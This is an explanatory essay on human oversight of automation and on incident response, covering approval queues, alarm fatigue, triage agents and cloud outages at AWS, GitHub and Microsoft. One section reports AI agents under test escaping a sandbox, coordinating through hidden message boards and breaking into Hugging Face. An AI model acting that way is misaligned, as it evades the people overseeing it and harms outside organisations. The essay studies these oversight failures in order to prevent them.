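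The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed these assumptions in 2019 and found that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the nose-down movement alone, without simulating the sensor failure that would cause it. On the flights that crashed, the same failure also set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude readings disagree, so the crews had to handle several problems at once. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that, years before the crashes, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the outcome as catastrophic.

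Four seconds is a far more realistic response time for pilots, who were already awake, trained and at the controls, than for an engineer in bed. But the error in the test also applies to cloud services. A drill that presents one clear alert measures how fast an operator can follow a runbook. In a large outage, dozens of alerts arrive together, some from healthy systems that depend on the broken one, and the operator has to find the one that matters.

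### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

All of these measurements describe operators as they are today. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes operators worse at the part of the job that remains.

Bainbridge argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails to handle something. To take over, operators need practised skills and a current picture of what the system is doing, and they get both from running it. Automation removes the routine cases that provided the practice, so operators act rarely, and only on cases the software couldn't handle. Bainbridge also noticed that the first operators of an automated plant had usually run it by hand before. They were "riding on their skills", as Reed quotes her in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, and the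 next generation would not have those skills.

Engineers who run software recognise the description. Great Circle (2026) argues that routine operations work kept people aware of the state of their systems as a side effect, and that teams notice the value of this awareness only once the work is gone. Reed, who coordinates incident response at the financial company Chime, adds that automation can hide a fault while compensating for it. For example, an autopilot may hold an aircraft straight by moving the rudder further and further to counter a mechanical problem. When it reaches its limit, it switches off, and the pilots suddenly have an aircraft that is badly out of balance.

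#### Which skills fade

Later research supports Bainbridge, with an important correction about which skills people lose. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. Even pilots who said they seldom practised could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand. They had much more trouble with the mental tasks of keeping track of where they were without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. The sample was small, and the study compared pilots at one time instead of following them for years.

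Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to point out growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were experienced, so if the AI caused the fall, it weakened a well-established skill within months. But the study was observational, and the patients or the workload may also have changed.

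For cloud services the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Reed describes a team that had two versions of a service, written in different programming languages, and needed to copy a missing feature from one to the other during an incident. The engineer who wrote the second version had left, and the responders hardly knew its language, so they asked an AI to write the code and couldn't review it properly. The code caused another incident. Reed thinks this made the whole episode two or three times longer, but admits he can't prove it. The responders had never had the skill, rather than losing it through disuse, which is Bainbridge's point about the second generation.

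#### Why the totals can improve anyway

Even if Bainbridge is right about the operators, automation may still be worth having. Suppose a service fails 100 times a year and an operator repairs each failure in 20 minutes, for a total of 2,000 minutes. The team then automates the routine repairs, so software fixes 95 of the failures in a minute each. The five hard ones now take the operator an hour each, because the operator is out of practice. Total repair time falls to 395 minutes. Automation would save time unless the hard cases took more than about six hours each.

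By the same figures, the team's median outage drops from 20 minutes to one, but its longest outage triples. Whether this is an improvement depends on the service. A shop benefits, because it loses sales in proportion to the minutes it is closed. A service where serious harm begins after 30 minutes is worse off, because five of the 100 failures now cause serious harm and none did before.

A team can't detect skill loss from operators' response times alone. Once software handles the easy failures, the average response time for the remaining failures rises even if no operator has lost any skill. A fair test uses drills of the same difficulty before and after the automation is introduced, with the automation switched off during the later drills.

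### Google's answer

Google's older guidance on being on call warns of "operational underload", in which engineers on a quiet service become overconfident or underconfident and discover the gaps in their knowledge only during an incident. It advises keeping teams small enough that every engineer is on call at least once or twice a quarter. Teams also practise troubleshooting in exercises called the "Wheel of Misfortune", and the whole company rehearses disasters once a year.

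In 2026, by contrast, Papapanagiotou and colleagues called it "counterproductive" to preserve manual repair skills artificially when manual repair can't keep up with the scale of the work. They argued that engineers should instead become architects who set limits on what AI repair agents may do, check the examples used to evaluate them, and govern their behaviour.

There is a good case for spending time on limits that prevent bad automatic repairs rather than on drilling operators in failover commands. An operator who can type a failover command from memory gains perhaps a minute over a colleague who has to look it up, and both are too slow for a service with a 99.99% availability target. A limit that prevents a bad repair helps every time the software runs. The pilots in the simulator also kept their hand skills with little practice, so drilling such skills may add little.

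But Google's design still depends on people who can diagnose. When its agent can't explain an incident, it leaves the incident to a person. When the layer that carries out repairs detects a high risk or an abnormal state, it withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and asks an engineer to approve the repair. In a catastrophic outage, engineers can also use an emergency button that pauses every agent at once. In each case somebody has to make a difficult judgement about a system that has just stopped behaving normally, which is the job Bainbridge said automation would leave to people. The agent's notes could save the operator a good deal of time if they lead towards the right diagnosis. Papapanagiotou and colleagues offer no evidence on how well engineers make such judgements after a few years as architects.

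Setting the limits also takes operational knowledge. An engineer who has never moved traffic out of a failing data centre will find it hard to decide how much spare capacity a rule should require before an agent may do so. Drills in diagnosis would serve both of Google's positions, and they needn't involve any typing. An engineer can look at the measurements from a past failure and say what is wrong and which repair would be dangerous, while a colleague times the answer.

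## Checking whether people will notice and keep up

A positive time margin shows only that an operator can handle one failure in time. Teams that rely on human approval or supervision also have to check whether the same person could handle ten in an hour and would recognise the one that matters.

### How a queue builds up

Suppose an AI repair agent needs approval for every change, and one reviewer checks its requests. A check takes five minutes on average, so the reviewer can handle 12 an hour. If 10 arrive each hour, the reviewer seems to have time to spare. But requests arrive at irregular moments and some take longer than others, so a queue forms. The average time from a request's arrival to a decision is

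**1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)**

At 10 requests an hour, this gives 1 ÷ (12 − 10) = 0.5 hours, of which 25 minutes are spent in the queue and five on the check.

| Requests per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 7 min 30 s |
| 8 | 67% | 15 min |
| 10 | 83% | 30 min |
| 11 | 92% | 60 min |
| 13 | 100% | no limit, because the backlog keeps growing |

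Increasing the load from 10 requests an hour to 11 doubles the delay. At 13 an hour, the reviewer falls behind by about one request an hour. After 40 hours of work, at least 40 requests are waiting on average, and a new one takes more than three hours to reach the front of the queue.

The formula is for an M/M/1 queue. It assumes one reviewer who never takes a break, requests that arrive independently at a steady average rate, and checks that vary randomly in length, with many short ones and a few long ones. It also assumes that nobody withdraws a request and that the queue has been running long enough for its average length to become steady. If every check took exactly five minutes, the average time from request to completed check at 10 requests an hour would be 17.5 minutes instead of 30. During an outage, the formula is more likely to underestimate this time than overestimate it, because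 one fault can trigger many requests at once. With spare capacity for two requests an hour, this reviewer would take about ten hours to clear a burst of 20 extra requests.

As with response times, the average wait doesn't show how long the slow cases take. Google's worked example allowed 17 minutes for a whole outage. If the reviewer takes requests in order and receives 10 an hour, 57% of them wait longer than that for a decision. To decide nine in ten requests within 17 minutes, the reviewer must receive slightly fewer than four an hour, which leaves about two thirds of the shift free. Managers will be tempted to fill that time with more work.

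With 10 changes arriving an hour, a second reviewer sharing the same queue would cut the average time from 30 minutes to about six. But hiring can't keep pace with software. The 200 agents in the earlier example, each making two changes a minute, would need 2,000 reviewers just to stop the backlog growing.

Hurrying is a much easier way to reduce delays. At 11 requests an hour, a reviewer who shortens each check from five minutes to four cuts the average delay from an hour to 15 minutes. The improvement shows up in the queue statistics at once, but the harm from shorter checks may not show up for months.

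### How many alarms a person can handle

Refineries and chemical plants dealt with this problem long before cloud services did. The usual targets for alarms per operator come from EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation.

EEMUA 191 treats an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal running as very likely to be acceptable. One every five minutes is manageable, one every two minutes is probably too demanding, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. ISA-18.2 similarly treats about six an hour as acceptable and about 12 as the most an operator can manage. It defines an alarm flood as beginning when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and recommends that floods take up less than 1% of the time.

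Alarm floods need their own limit because a daily average can hide them. A plant could have 144 alarms in half an hour and none for the rest of the day, and still average six an hour. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion. That is one every 2.4 seconds, too fast for anyone to read them, let alone decide which mattered.

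These limits come from industrial experience with control rooms, where the operator is awake and watching a familiar plant. They are probably too high for approval requests, because a reviewer has to judge whether somebody else's proposed action is right, while an operator can often answer an alarm with a standard action. Google's on-call guidance is far stricter, allowing two incidents in a 12-hour shift because each takes about six hours to handle properly, including the analysis and write-up.

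### Approval by habit

A reviewer with plenty of time may still stop reading the requests. Lyons (2026), in *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, interviewed Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, who said that people "are not terribly consistent". According to The Next Web's article on the interview, he argues that human approval should not be treated as the gold standard, because approvers' attention soon fades. The article lists alarm fatigue, the limits of repeated decision-making and the normalisation of deviance, in which people get used to cutting a corner because nothing bad happened the last time. The headline attributes the view to Amazon, but it comes from a phone interview with one executive, and Amazon sells the kind of automation that would replace the approvers.

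Suppose one request in a hundred is wrong and a reviewer sees 10 requests an hour. The reviewer will meet a bad one about every ten hours. Someone who approves everything unread will make the right decision 99% of the time, so their record will look almost the same as a careful colleague's.

Laboratory studies also show that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that most of these extra misses disappeared if people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that many volunteers had pressed the button too soon. In later experiments with harder pictures, people still missed some rare targets even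 when they could correct themselves. A short delay between approval and action might therefore let people catch some mistakes, though approving a repair is a different task from searching a picture.

### When software sorts the queue

Microsoft tested an AI agent that decides which cases people need to see. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 security analysts judged suspicious e-mails that Microsoft employees had reported. Most such reports are false alarms, and only 11 of the 93 e-mails in the sample were malicious.

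Each analyst judged 25 e-mails. A control group of 52 worked through them in random order without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the e-mails it had labelled malicious first. The remaining 59 had the same order but didn't know that an agent had chosen it. The agent had made no mistakes on the original sample, so Bono planted two in each queue by making it appear that the agent had labelled one real threat harmless and one harmless e-mail malicious.

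Analysts who saw the verdicts found 6.5 times as many threats per minute of work as the control group. They found about three times as many when Bono assumed more threats in the queue and an agent with 80% accuracy. The analysts' F1 score, which combines the share of threats caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 77% higher than the control group's, or 48% higher with the less accurate agent.

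Both results are for a setup in which the agent closes every e-mail it classifies as harmless and people read only the rest, as in Microsoft's product. Roughly four fifths of the gain in speed came from this division of work, which left the analysts much less to read.

Analysts in the trial also read the e-mails that the agent would have closed, and they deferred to its verdicts on these. When the agent wrongly called a threat harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. They were more careful with e-mails at the front of the queue. They spent 53% more time than the control group on malicious e-mails and were not significantly more likely to accept a false "malicious" verdict.

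The control group had a better record, but it also called 35% of harmless e-mails malicious, compared with 14% for analysts who saw the verdicts. Applying these rates to a larger queue of 1,000 e-mails, 120 of them threats, shows the trade-off. An agent that catches 80% of the threats and is right in 80% of its "malicious" verdicts would close 880 e-mails, including 24 threats.

| Who reads the 880 closed e-mails | Missed threats recovered (of 24) | False alarms |
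|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Analysts who see the verdict | about 13 | about 120 |
| Analysts who don't see the verdict | about 20 | about 300 |

Bono concludes that there is little point in showing people the closed e-mails. That may be right for phishing reports, but if each mistake could wipe a database, recovering 13 of 24 would be well worth the effort.

The trial is weaker evidence about habit, because 25 e-mails are too few to show what happens after months of approvals. Bono also works for Microsoft and was testing its product, and the false verdicts were artificial. The analysts had read that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time, so some deference was sensible. Brandwine and Bono are mostly talking about different things, since Brandwine objects to asking people to approve everything and Bono measured the benefit of asking them about less.

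For repairs, a team could use software to sort requests and send people the few where their judgement may change the outcome. On a random sample of the rest, reviewers could record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. The team can also plant requests it knows are bad, with the approval button disconnected from the real system, and count how many the reviewers reject. Airport security staff already take a test like this when their scanners display images of weapons that aren't in the bag.

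### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers need both the power to act and enough understanding to recognise when they should. In the summer of 2026, staff at OpenAI had the power to act for weeks before they understood enough to recognise that they should.

OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Some of the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents had also been leaving each other messages in an internal store of software packages. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's side of the timeline comes from the technical report it published on 26 August.

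| Date (2026) | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | |
| 4–6 July | The package store fails. Responders find that agents have taken control of it, shut it down and make repairs | |
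| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | | Agents break into live systems over a weekend. Staff detect the intrusion and cut off network access |
| 16 July | | The company discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | A new alert reports unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | |
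| 20 July | Staff connect the two cases, tell Hugging Face and begin containment | Staff confirm that stolen credentials match |
| 21 July | The company discloses its role | |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | |

#### Why the early signs led nowhere

The responders on 27 June knew much of what was happening, including that the activity came from ExploitGym and that agents were using the package store to leave messages for each other and to get into other parts of the network. They probably found it easier to let the test continue because suspicious network activity looks less alarming during a hacking exercise.

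Eight days later, responders took the failed package store offline the same day the alert came, withdrew the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's developer. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Someone in the company had seen the board in May, and the on-call responders had found it in June. The repair therefore addressed the security flaw but not the agents' habit of working together to get around their restrictions.

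The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents set up a new message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that more than 50 agents joined the board within hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

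The May sighting also left time to act. The internal team saw the board in use 16 days before OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June, and that model could read the messages earlier ones had left (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but adds that it is judging with hindsight. That caution is fair, because judging the people on duty would require knowing how many similar alerts they had closed in those weeks and how many of those had been harmless. It is a better defense of the May team than of the company in July, when three separate episodes had involved the same package store.

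#### How Hugging Face noticed and explained the attack

Hugging Face was slow to notice for a different reason. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) explains that several of the company's security tools picked up signs of the intrusion, but nobody gave the alerts a high enough priority or connected them during the attack. The company finally discovered the attack through a system that uses language models to sort security signals and look for connections between them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

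Human reviewers could not have kept up with the volume in any case. The attackers' logs contained about 17,600 actions, 7,677 of them on Saturday 11 July. At 12 actions an hour, a person would need 640 hours to check that Saturday's logs. Hugging Face used AI to analyse the logs and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It first had to switch to a model on its own machines, because commercial models would not process the attack commands.

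The outside investigators had the same problem. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from the AI evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had AI agents read most of the material, used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, and warn that the agents made errors that took some time to catch. The investigators could manage the volume with AI analysis, but they could not check much of it by hand.

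#### Reconciling the dates

The published timelines differ in several places, mostly because they count different things:

- **The start of the attack.** Wijk and colleagues give both 7 and 8 July for the start of the test runs. OpenAI says that hacking tests resumed on 7 July and that the relevant events began on the 8th, so the earlier date probably refers to the restart.
- **The length of the attack.** Hugging Face's record begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, which was still the evening of 8 July in California. It includes the agents' earlier activity outside Hugging Face. OpenAI dates the break-in to Hugging Face's live systems to 11–13 July.
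- **The outage.** Willison worked from a conference talk that OpenAI gave on 5 August, and lists the outage and the response together under 4 July. The later report has the failure late on 4 July, the alert on the 5th and repairs on the 5th and 6th.
- **OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face.** Willison lists it under 16 July, the day of Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI's report gives 17 July.
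- **Hugging Face's technical report.** Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates it to 29 July, but Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) carries the date 27 July.

Hugging Face's disclosure, published on a Thursday, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". The last recorded attack action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after staff had cut off network access. Both are consistent with detection on that Monday.

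These differences do not change the main intervals. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in seven days after the attack ended and 55 days after the first sighting in May. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or response, so the company's own account is the only detailed source on what its staff knew before 17 July.

#### What faster reactions could have changed

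Faster reactions would have helped Hugging Face. According to Willison, the agents went from first running code on one part of its systems to gaining administrator control of several clusters in under 13 hours. If the first serious signal had woken a responder on Saturday, that responder might have had most of that time to act.

At OpenAI, 14 days passed between the June alert and the break-in. Even if the staff had needed a day to decide and another to shut everything down, they would have had 12 days to spare. They responded to the alert and decided to let the test run. They also responded to the July outage within a day. The 19 July alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, so even an instant response could not have prevented that attack.

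Stopping the June test might not have been enough either. OpenAI stopped its hacking tests in July, but agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. To use those 14 days well, someone with authority had to understand that agents were cooperating to escape their restrictions, and keep the tests stopped until the agents were no longer doing so.

Better automatic detection would address part of this problem. OpenAI later ran the review system from its commercial products on recordings of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. But the monitoring tool's alert on 27 June was also correct, and people could have made the same decision after a second correct alert.

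A team can make that less likely by deciding in advance which alerts an on-call operator may not close alone. Alerts about an agent acting outside its permissions are good candidates, especially if somebody has seen the same behaviour before. These alerts should go to someone who can stop the work, along with any earlier sightings. The team can test this by spreading the signs of a past incident over several weeks of ordinary shifts and recording how long it takes someone to connect them.

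## Recognising when automatic recovery makes a failure worse

An on-call operator who notices a failure in time still has to work out what is keeping it going. The cause is usually a broken machine or a bad change, but sometimes it is the repair software. An operator who doesn't recognise this may wait for the software to finish while it makes the failure worse.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

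Late on 19 October 2025, automation at AWS emptied the address record for DynamoDB, a database service, in the Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, and the disruption lasted until the next afternoon. The times below are in Pacific time and come from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

| Time | Since the start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | 0 | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty |
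| 12:38 a.m. | 50 min | Engineers identify the record as the source |
| 2:25 a.m. | 2 h 37 min | Engineers finish restoring the record |
| 4:14 a.m. | 4 h 26 min | Engineers cut incoming work and begin restarting the server managers |
| 5:28 a.m. | 5 h 40 min | The server managers have recovered |
| 6:52 a.m. | 7 h 4 min | Monitoring detects that health checks are failing |
| 9:36 a.m. | 9 h 48 min | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
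| 10:36 a.m. | 10 h 48 min | The backlog of network settings clears |
| 2:09 p.m. | 14 h 21 min | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |

#### How two programs emptied the record

To connect to DynamoDB, a program looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numeric addresses of load balancers that can take the request. A program called the DNS Planner writes plans that list the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. Another program, the DNS Enactor, puts the plans into effect. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate locations, so updates continue if one location fails.

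That night, two of the copies and a clean-up job got in each other's way. The plan numbers here are invented:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the plan in force. It is, and A doesn't check again.
2. Other updates block A on several addresses, so it has to keep retrying. Meanwhile, the Planner produces many more plans.
3. Enactor B picks up plan 150, quickly applies it to every address and starts a clean-up job, which deletes plans much older than 150.
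4. At about the same time, A reaches DynamoDB's main address for the region and overwrites plan 150 with plan 110.
5. The clean-up job deletes plan 110 because it is so old. But plan 110 is now in use, so the record loses all its addresses.

Checking again just before writing would have stopped A. Even after A's mistake, a rule against deleting a plan in use would probably have saved the record.

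The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply a later plan. AWS doesn't explain exactly what blocked them. Running three Enactors protects against the loss of one, but all three depended on the same damaged state, so people had to repair it.

AWS says its teams began investigating immediately, so a faster response to the alert would have saved little time. Finding the source of the failure took 50 minutes. Restoring the DNS record took another 1 hour 47 minutes, partly because the outage had broken internal tools that the engineers needed. Some customers then waited up to 15 minutes more for their cached DNS results to expire. DynamoDB's own disruption lasted 2 hours 52 minutes, more than three times what a 99.99% availability target allows in a year.

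#### The server manager that could not catch up

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, uses a program to manage the physical servers they run on. The program holds a lease on each server and must renew it every few minutes by checking the server's state, which requires DynamoDB. During the DynamoDB outage, the checks failed and the leases gradually expired. Virtual machines that were already running kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

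When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., the manager tried to renew all the missing leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each time-out added another attempt to the queue, a state AWS calls congestive collapse.

A program can be busy and achieve nothing. Suppose it handles 100 attempts a minute, and an attempt expires after 10 minutes. It can clear a queue of 500 in five minutes, so every attempt succeeds. But if the queue holds 5,000, the last attempt waits 50 minutes, and after the first 10 minutes every attempt the program reaches has already expired. Each expired attempt goes to the back of the queue, where it will expire again.

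AWS had no established procedure for this situation, and engineers tried several measures before one worked. At 4:14 a.m. they restricted incoming work and began restarting selected managers, which emptied the queues. All the leases had been restored 74 minutes later.

#### Health checks that removed working machines

New virtual machines could now start, but the separate program that sent them their network settings had a large backlog. AWS's load balancers began using new machines before their settings arrived. Health checks on those machines alternated between failing and passing, even when the machines behind them were sound. Each failure took capacity out of service until the next pass restored it.

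This switching overloaded the health-check system. Its checks ran late, and the delays triggered automatic failovers that removed capacity from whole locations. Customers saw connection errors when the remaining machines could not carry the load.

The errors began at 5:30 a.m. Monitoring detected the problem 82 minutes later, and engineers took another 2 hours 44 minutes to switch off automatic failover. By then, failover was doing more harm than the fault that had triggered it. Switching it off brought the healthy machines back and resolved the connection errors, an hour before the network backlog cleared.

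Other automation acted on the same faulty signals. After failed health checks, software terminated machines that supported Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, when replacements were hard to start. Redshift, a data-analysis service, tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, but it couldn't get replacements, and some customers' databases were unusable until 4:05 a.m. the following day. The disruption to both services would have been less severe if the software had confirmed that it could get a replacement before it removed the original.

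### Metastable failure

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) named failures like the server manager's "metastable failures", meaning overloads that keep themselves going after the event that set them off has ended. The event is the trigger, and whatever keeps the overload going is the sustaining effect.

In this framework, a system with plenty of spare capacity is *stable* because it recovers from any temporary overload. A busier system is *vulnerable*. It works normally, but a large enough trigger can push it into a *metastable* state, in which it does very little useful work and doesn't recover by itself.

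Operators choose to run vulnerable systems because those systems cost less. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, which stores recent answers, lets the service handle 3,000 requests a second if the cache answers 90% of them. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. Restarting the cache may not help, because an empty cache refills from the database's answers and the database is too overloaded to give many.

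#### A retry storm in numbers

Most programs resend a request if they get no answer, which is a simple kind of automatic recovery. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a server that can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients send another copy of a request every four steps until they get an answer. The example below uses those settings, treats a step as a second, and adds a surge that raises the load to 60 requests a second.

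During the surge the backlog grows by 25 requests a second. The length of the surge decides what happens next:

| | Surge of 4 seconds | Surge of 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog when the surge ends | 100 requests | 200 requests |
| Wait for a new request | 2.9 s | 5.7 s |
| Copies sent of each new request | 1 | 2, and later 3 or more |
| Load once the effects of the surge have passed | 30 a second | 60 a second, and later 90 or more |
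| Result | The backlog clears in 20 seconds | The backlog keeps growing |

After the longer surge, customers again make only 30 new requests a second, fewer than the 35 the server can process. But each request waits more than four seconds, so an automatic retry sends a second copy, and the server receives 60 requests a second. When the wait passes eight seconds, a third copy arrives too.

The tipping point is a backlog of 140 requests (4 × 35), which this surge reaches in less than six seconds, too fast for any operator to prevent the failure by hand. A quick response still makes recovery easier, because the longer the overload lasts, the more customers the operator has to turn away to end it. To bring the load below capacity, new requests have to drop under 17.5 a second while each request arrives twice, and under 12 once each arrives three times.

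Limiting each client to one retry would not prevent this failure, because two copies of each request are already too many. Farahbakhsh and colleagues recommend exponential backoff, in which clients wait increasingly long between attempts. With the numbers above, backoff works only if new requests also start with the longer wait. If each new request still sent its first retry after four seconds, the load would stay at 60.

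Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer a server that answers original requests before retries. Retries then can't crowd out new work, and the server can use its spare capacity of five requests a second to clear the backlog.

#### How common these failures are

Huang and colleagues described 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, one from inside Twitter and the rest from a search of hundreds of public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of the publicly reported failures. The outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable. The reports often lacked detail, so the researchers had to use their judgement, and some cases are only plausibly metastable.

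By that definition, the second stage of the October 2025 outage was metastable. DynamoDB had recovered, but the server managers remained stuck for almost two hours until engineers intervened. The empty address record was a different kind of failure, since no overload was keeping it empty. The health checks are harder to classify because they created extra load for themselves, but the network backlog that had triggered them was still there when engineers intervened.

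### When the repair is the sustaining effect

Client retries can keep a failure going, and so can the software that manages a service. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident at a large gaming platform whose cluster manager was supposed to keep a minimum number of servers active. If a server stopped sending heartbeats, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one.

Some servers crashed, and the remaining ones became so overloaded that they missed heartbeats, so the manager put them to sleep as well. Putting a server to sleep was almost instant, but waking one took much longer. By the time the new servers were ready, the old ones were asleep, so the new ones were overloaded too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered.

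Both parts of this system tried to restore normal service, and neither had an obvious defect by itself. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that this is typical. In their view, metastable failure is caused by a cycle in which each component's attempt to recover disturbs another, and defining it as overload misses that cause. Their definition covers more cases, including systems that swing back and forth. The older definition, based on overload, is easier to use during an outage because an operator can measure load long before anyone has worked out the cycle.

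The team's remedy is for the cluster manager to wake a replacement immediately but delay the harmful action, the sleep command, for longer than the wake-up time plus the heartbeat time-out. If waking takes 60 seconds and the time-out is 10 seconds, the delay should be more than 70 seconds. They proved that this works in a simplified model where overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. The remedy doesn't depend on why heartbeats are missing, so it could also help with causes that nobody has foreseen.

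### GitHub's failover in October 2018

A repair that runs only once can also do lasting damage. At 22:52 UTC on 21 October 2018, maintenance work at GitHub, a code-hosting service, cut the connection between its US East Coast network hub and its main data centre. Engineers restored the connection in 43 seconds, but the service remained degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, according to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018).

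While the connection was down, the program that manages GitHub's databases promoted copies on the West Coast to primaries. When it returned, GitHub's applications began writing to them. The East Coast databases held a few seconds of data that had never reached the West Coast, including 954 writes on one of the busiest clusters. Each coast now had data that the other lacked, so GitHub could not simply switch back.

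The first alerts came two minutes after the network break, when the network was working again but the data had already diverged. Engineers did not see until 23:02 that the databases were in an unexpected arrangement. By the time they were weighing their options, the West Coast databases held more than half an hour of customers' data. In Waghmare and Sufi's undo experiments, another writer's work also limited how long a clean reversal was possible.

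Engineers chose to protect the data and accept a longer outage. Applications in the east had to send each write across the country, which made the site unusable for many people. Restoring several terabytes from backups took hours. The databases then caught up more slowly than expected because load increased as users in Europe and America started work.

If the software had waited one minute before switching, none of this would have happened. But it could not predict that the break would last 43 seconds, and waiting a minute in a real failure would use nearly a quarter of the monthly downtime allowed by a 99.99% availability target. The software had followed its configuration, which mistakenly permitted a database arrangement that the applications could not support. GitHub decided to prevent automatic promotion between regions but considered promotion within a region generally safe.

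### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, automatic failover helped spread a fault through the servers that connect users to Microsoft's e-mail service. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* says the impact lasted from 16:20 UTC that day to 16:10 the next, or 23 hours 50 minutes.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a hidden Windows defect that made these servers stop responding under heavy load. Maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams chat traffic had moved onto the same servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

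During a Microsoft 365 outage, software moved traffic from locked-up servers to healthy ones, which then locked up too. More than 80% of the servers stopped responding in under two hours, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's preliminary report. CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe*, based on traffic data from the network-monitoring company Kentik, also describes automated failover overloading servers that still worked.

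Failover can turn a partial failure into a total one. For example, ten servers might each be able to handle 100 requests a second, with a total of 780 arriving. If one server fails, the others take about 87 each, and if two fail, they take 97.5. When a third fails, the remaining seven receive about 111 each, and all of them fail. If the software had instead turned away 80 requests a second, the seven servers could have handled the other 700, about 90% of the total.

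Recovery at Microsoft was slow because waiting traffic overloaded servers as soon as they restarted. The company's usual rollback tools didn't help because the faulty change was more than three months old. Engineers began restoring the earlier code at 07:20 UTC on Friday, which was 2:20 a.m. in New York and many hours after the American peak. This outage was therefore probably metastable as well, with stored-up demand and repeated connection attempts keeping the load high enough to trigger the defect.

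### Warning signs and cures

These outages had different causes, but an operator could have looked for similar signs in several of them.

| Sign | Where it appeared | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The original fault has gone but the errors continue | AWS's server managers after 2:25 a.m. | Reduce incoming work, then clear the queues |
| The server receives more requests but completes fewer useful ones | The retry storm | Restrict retries and turn away some new requests |
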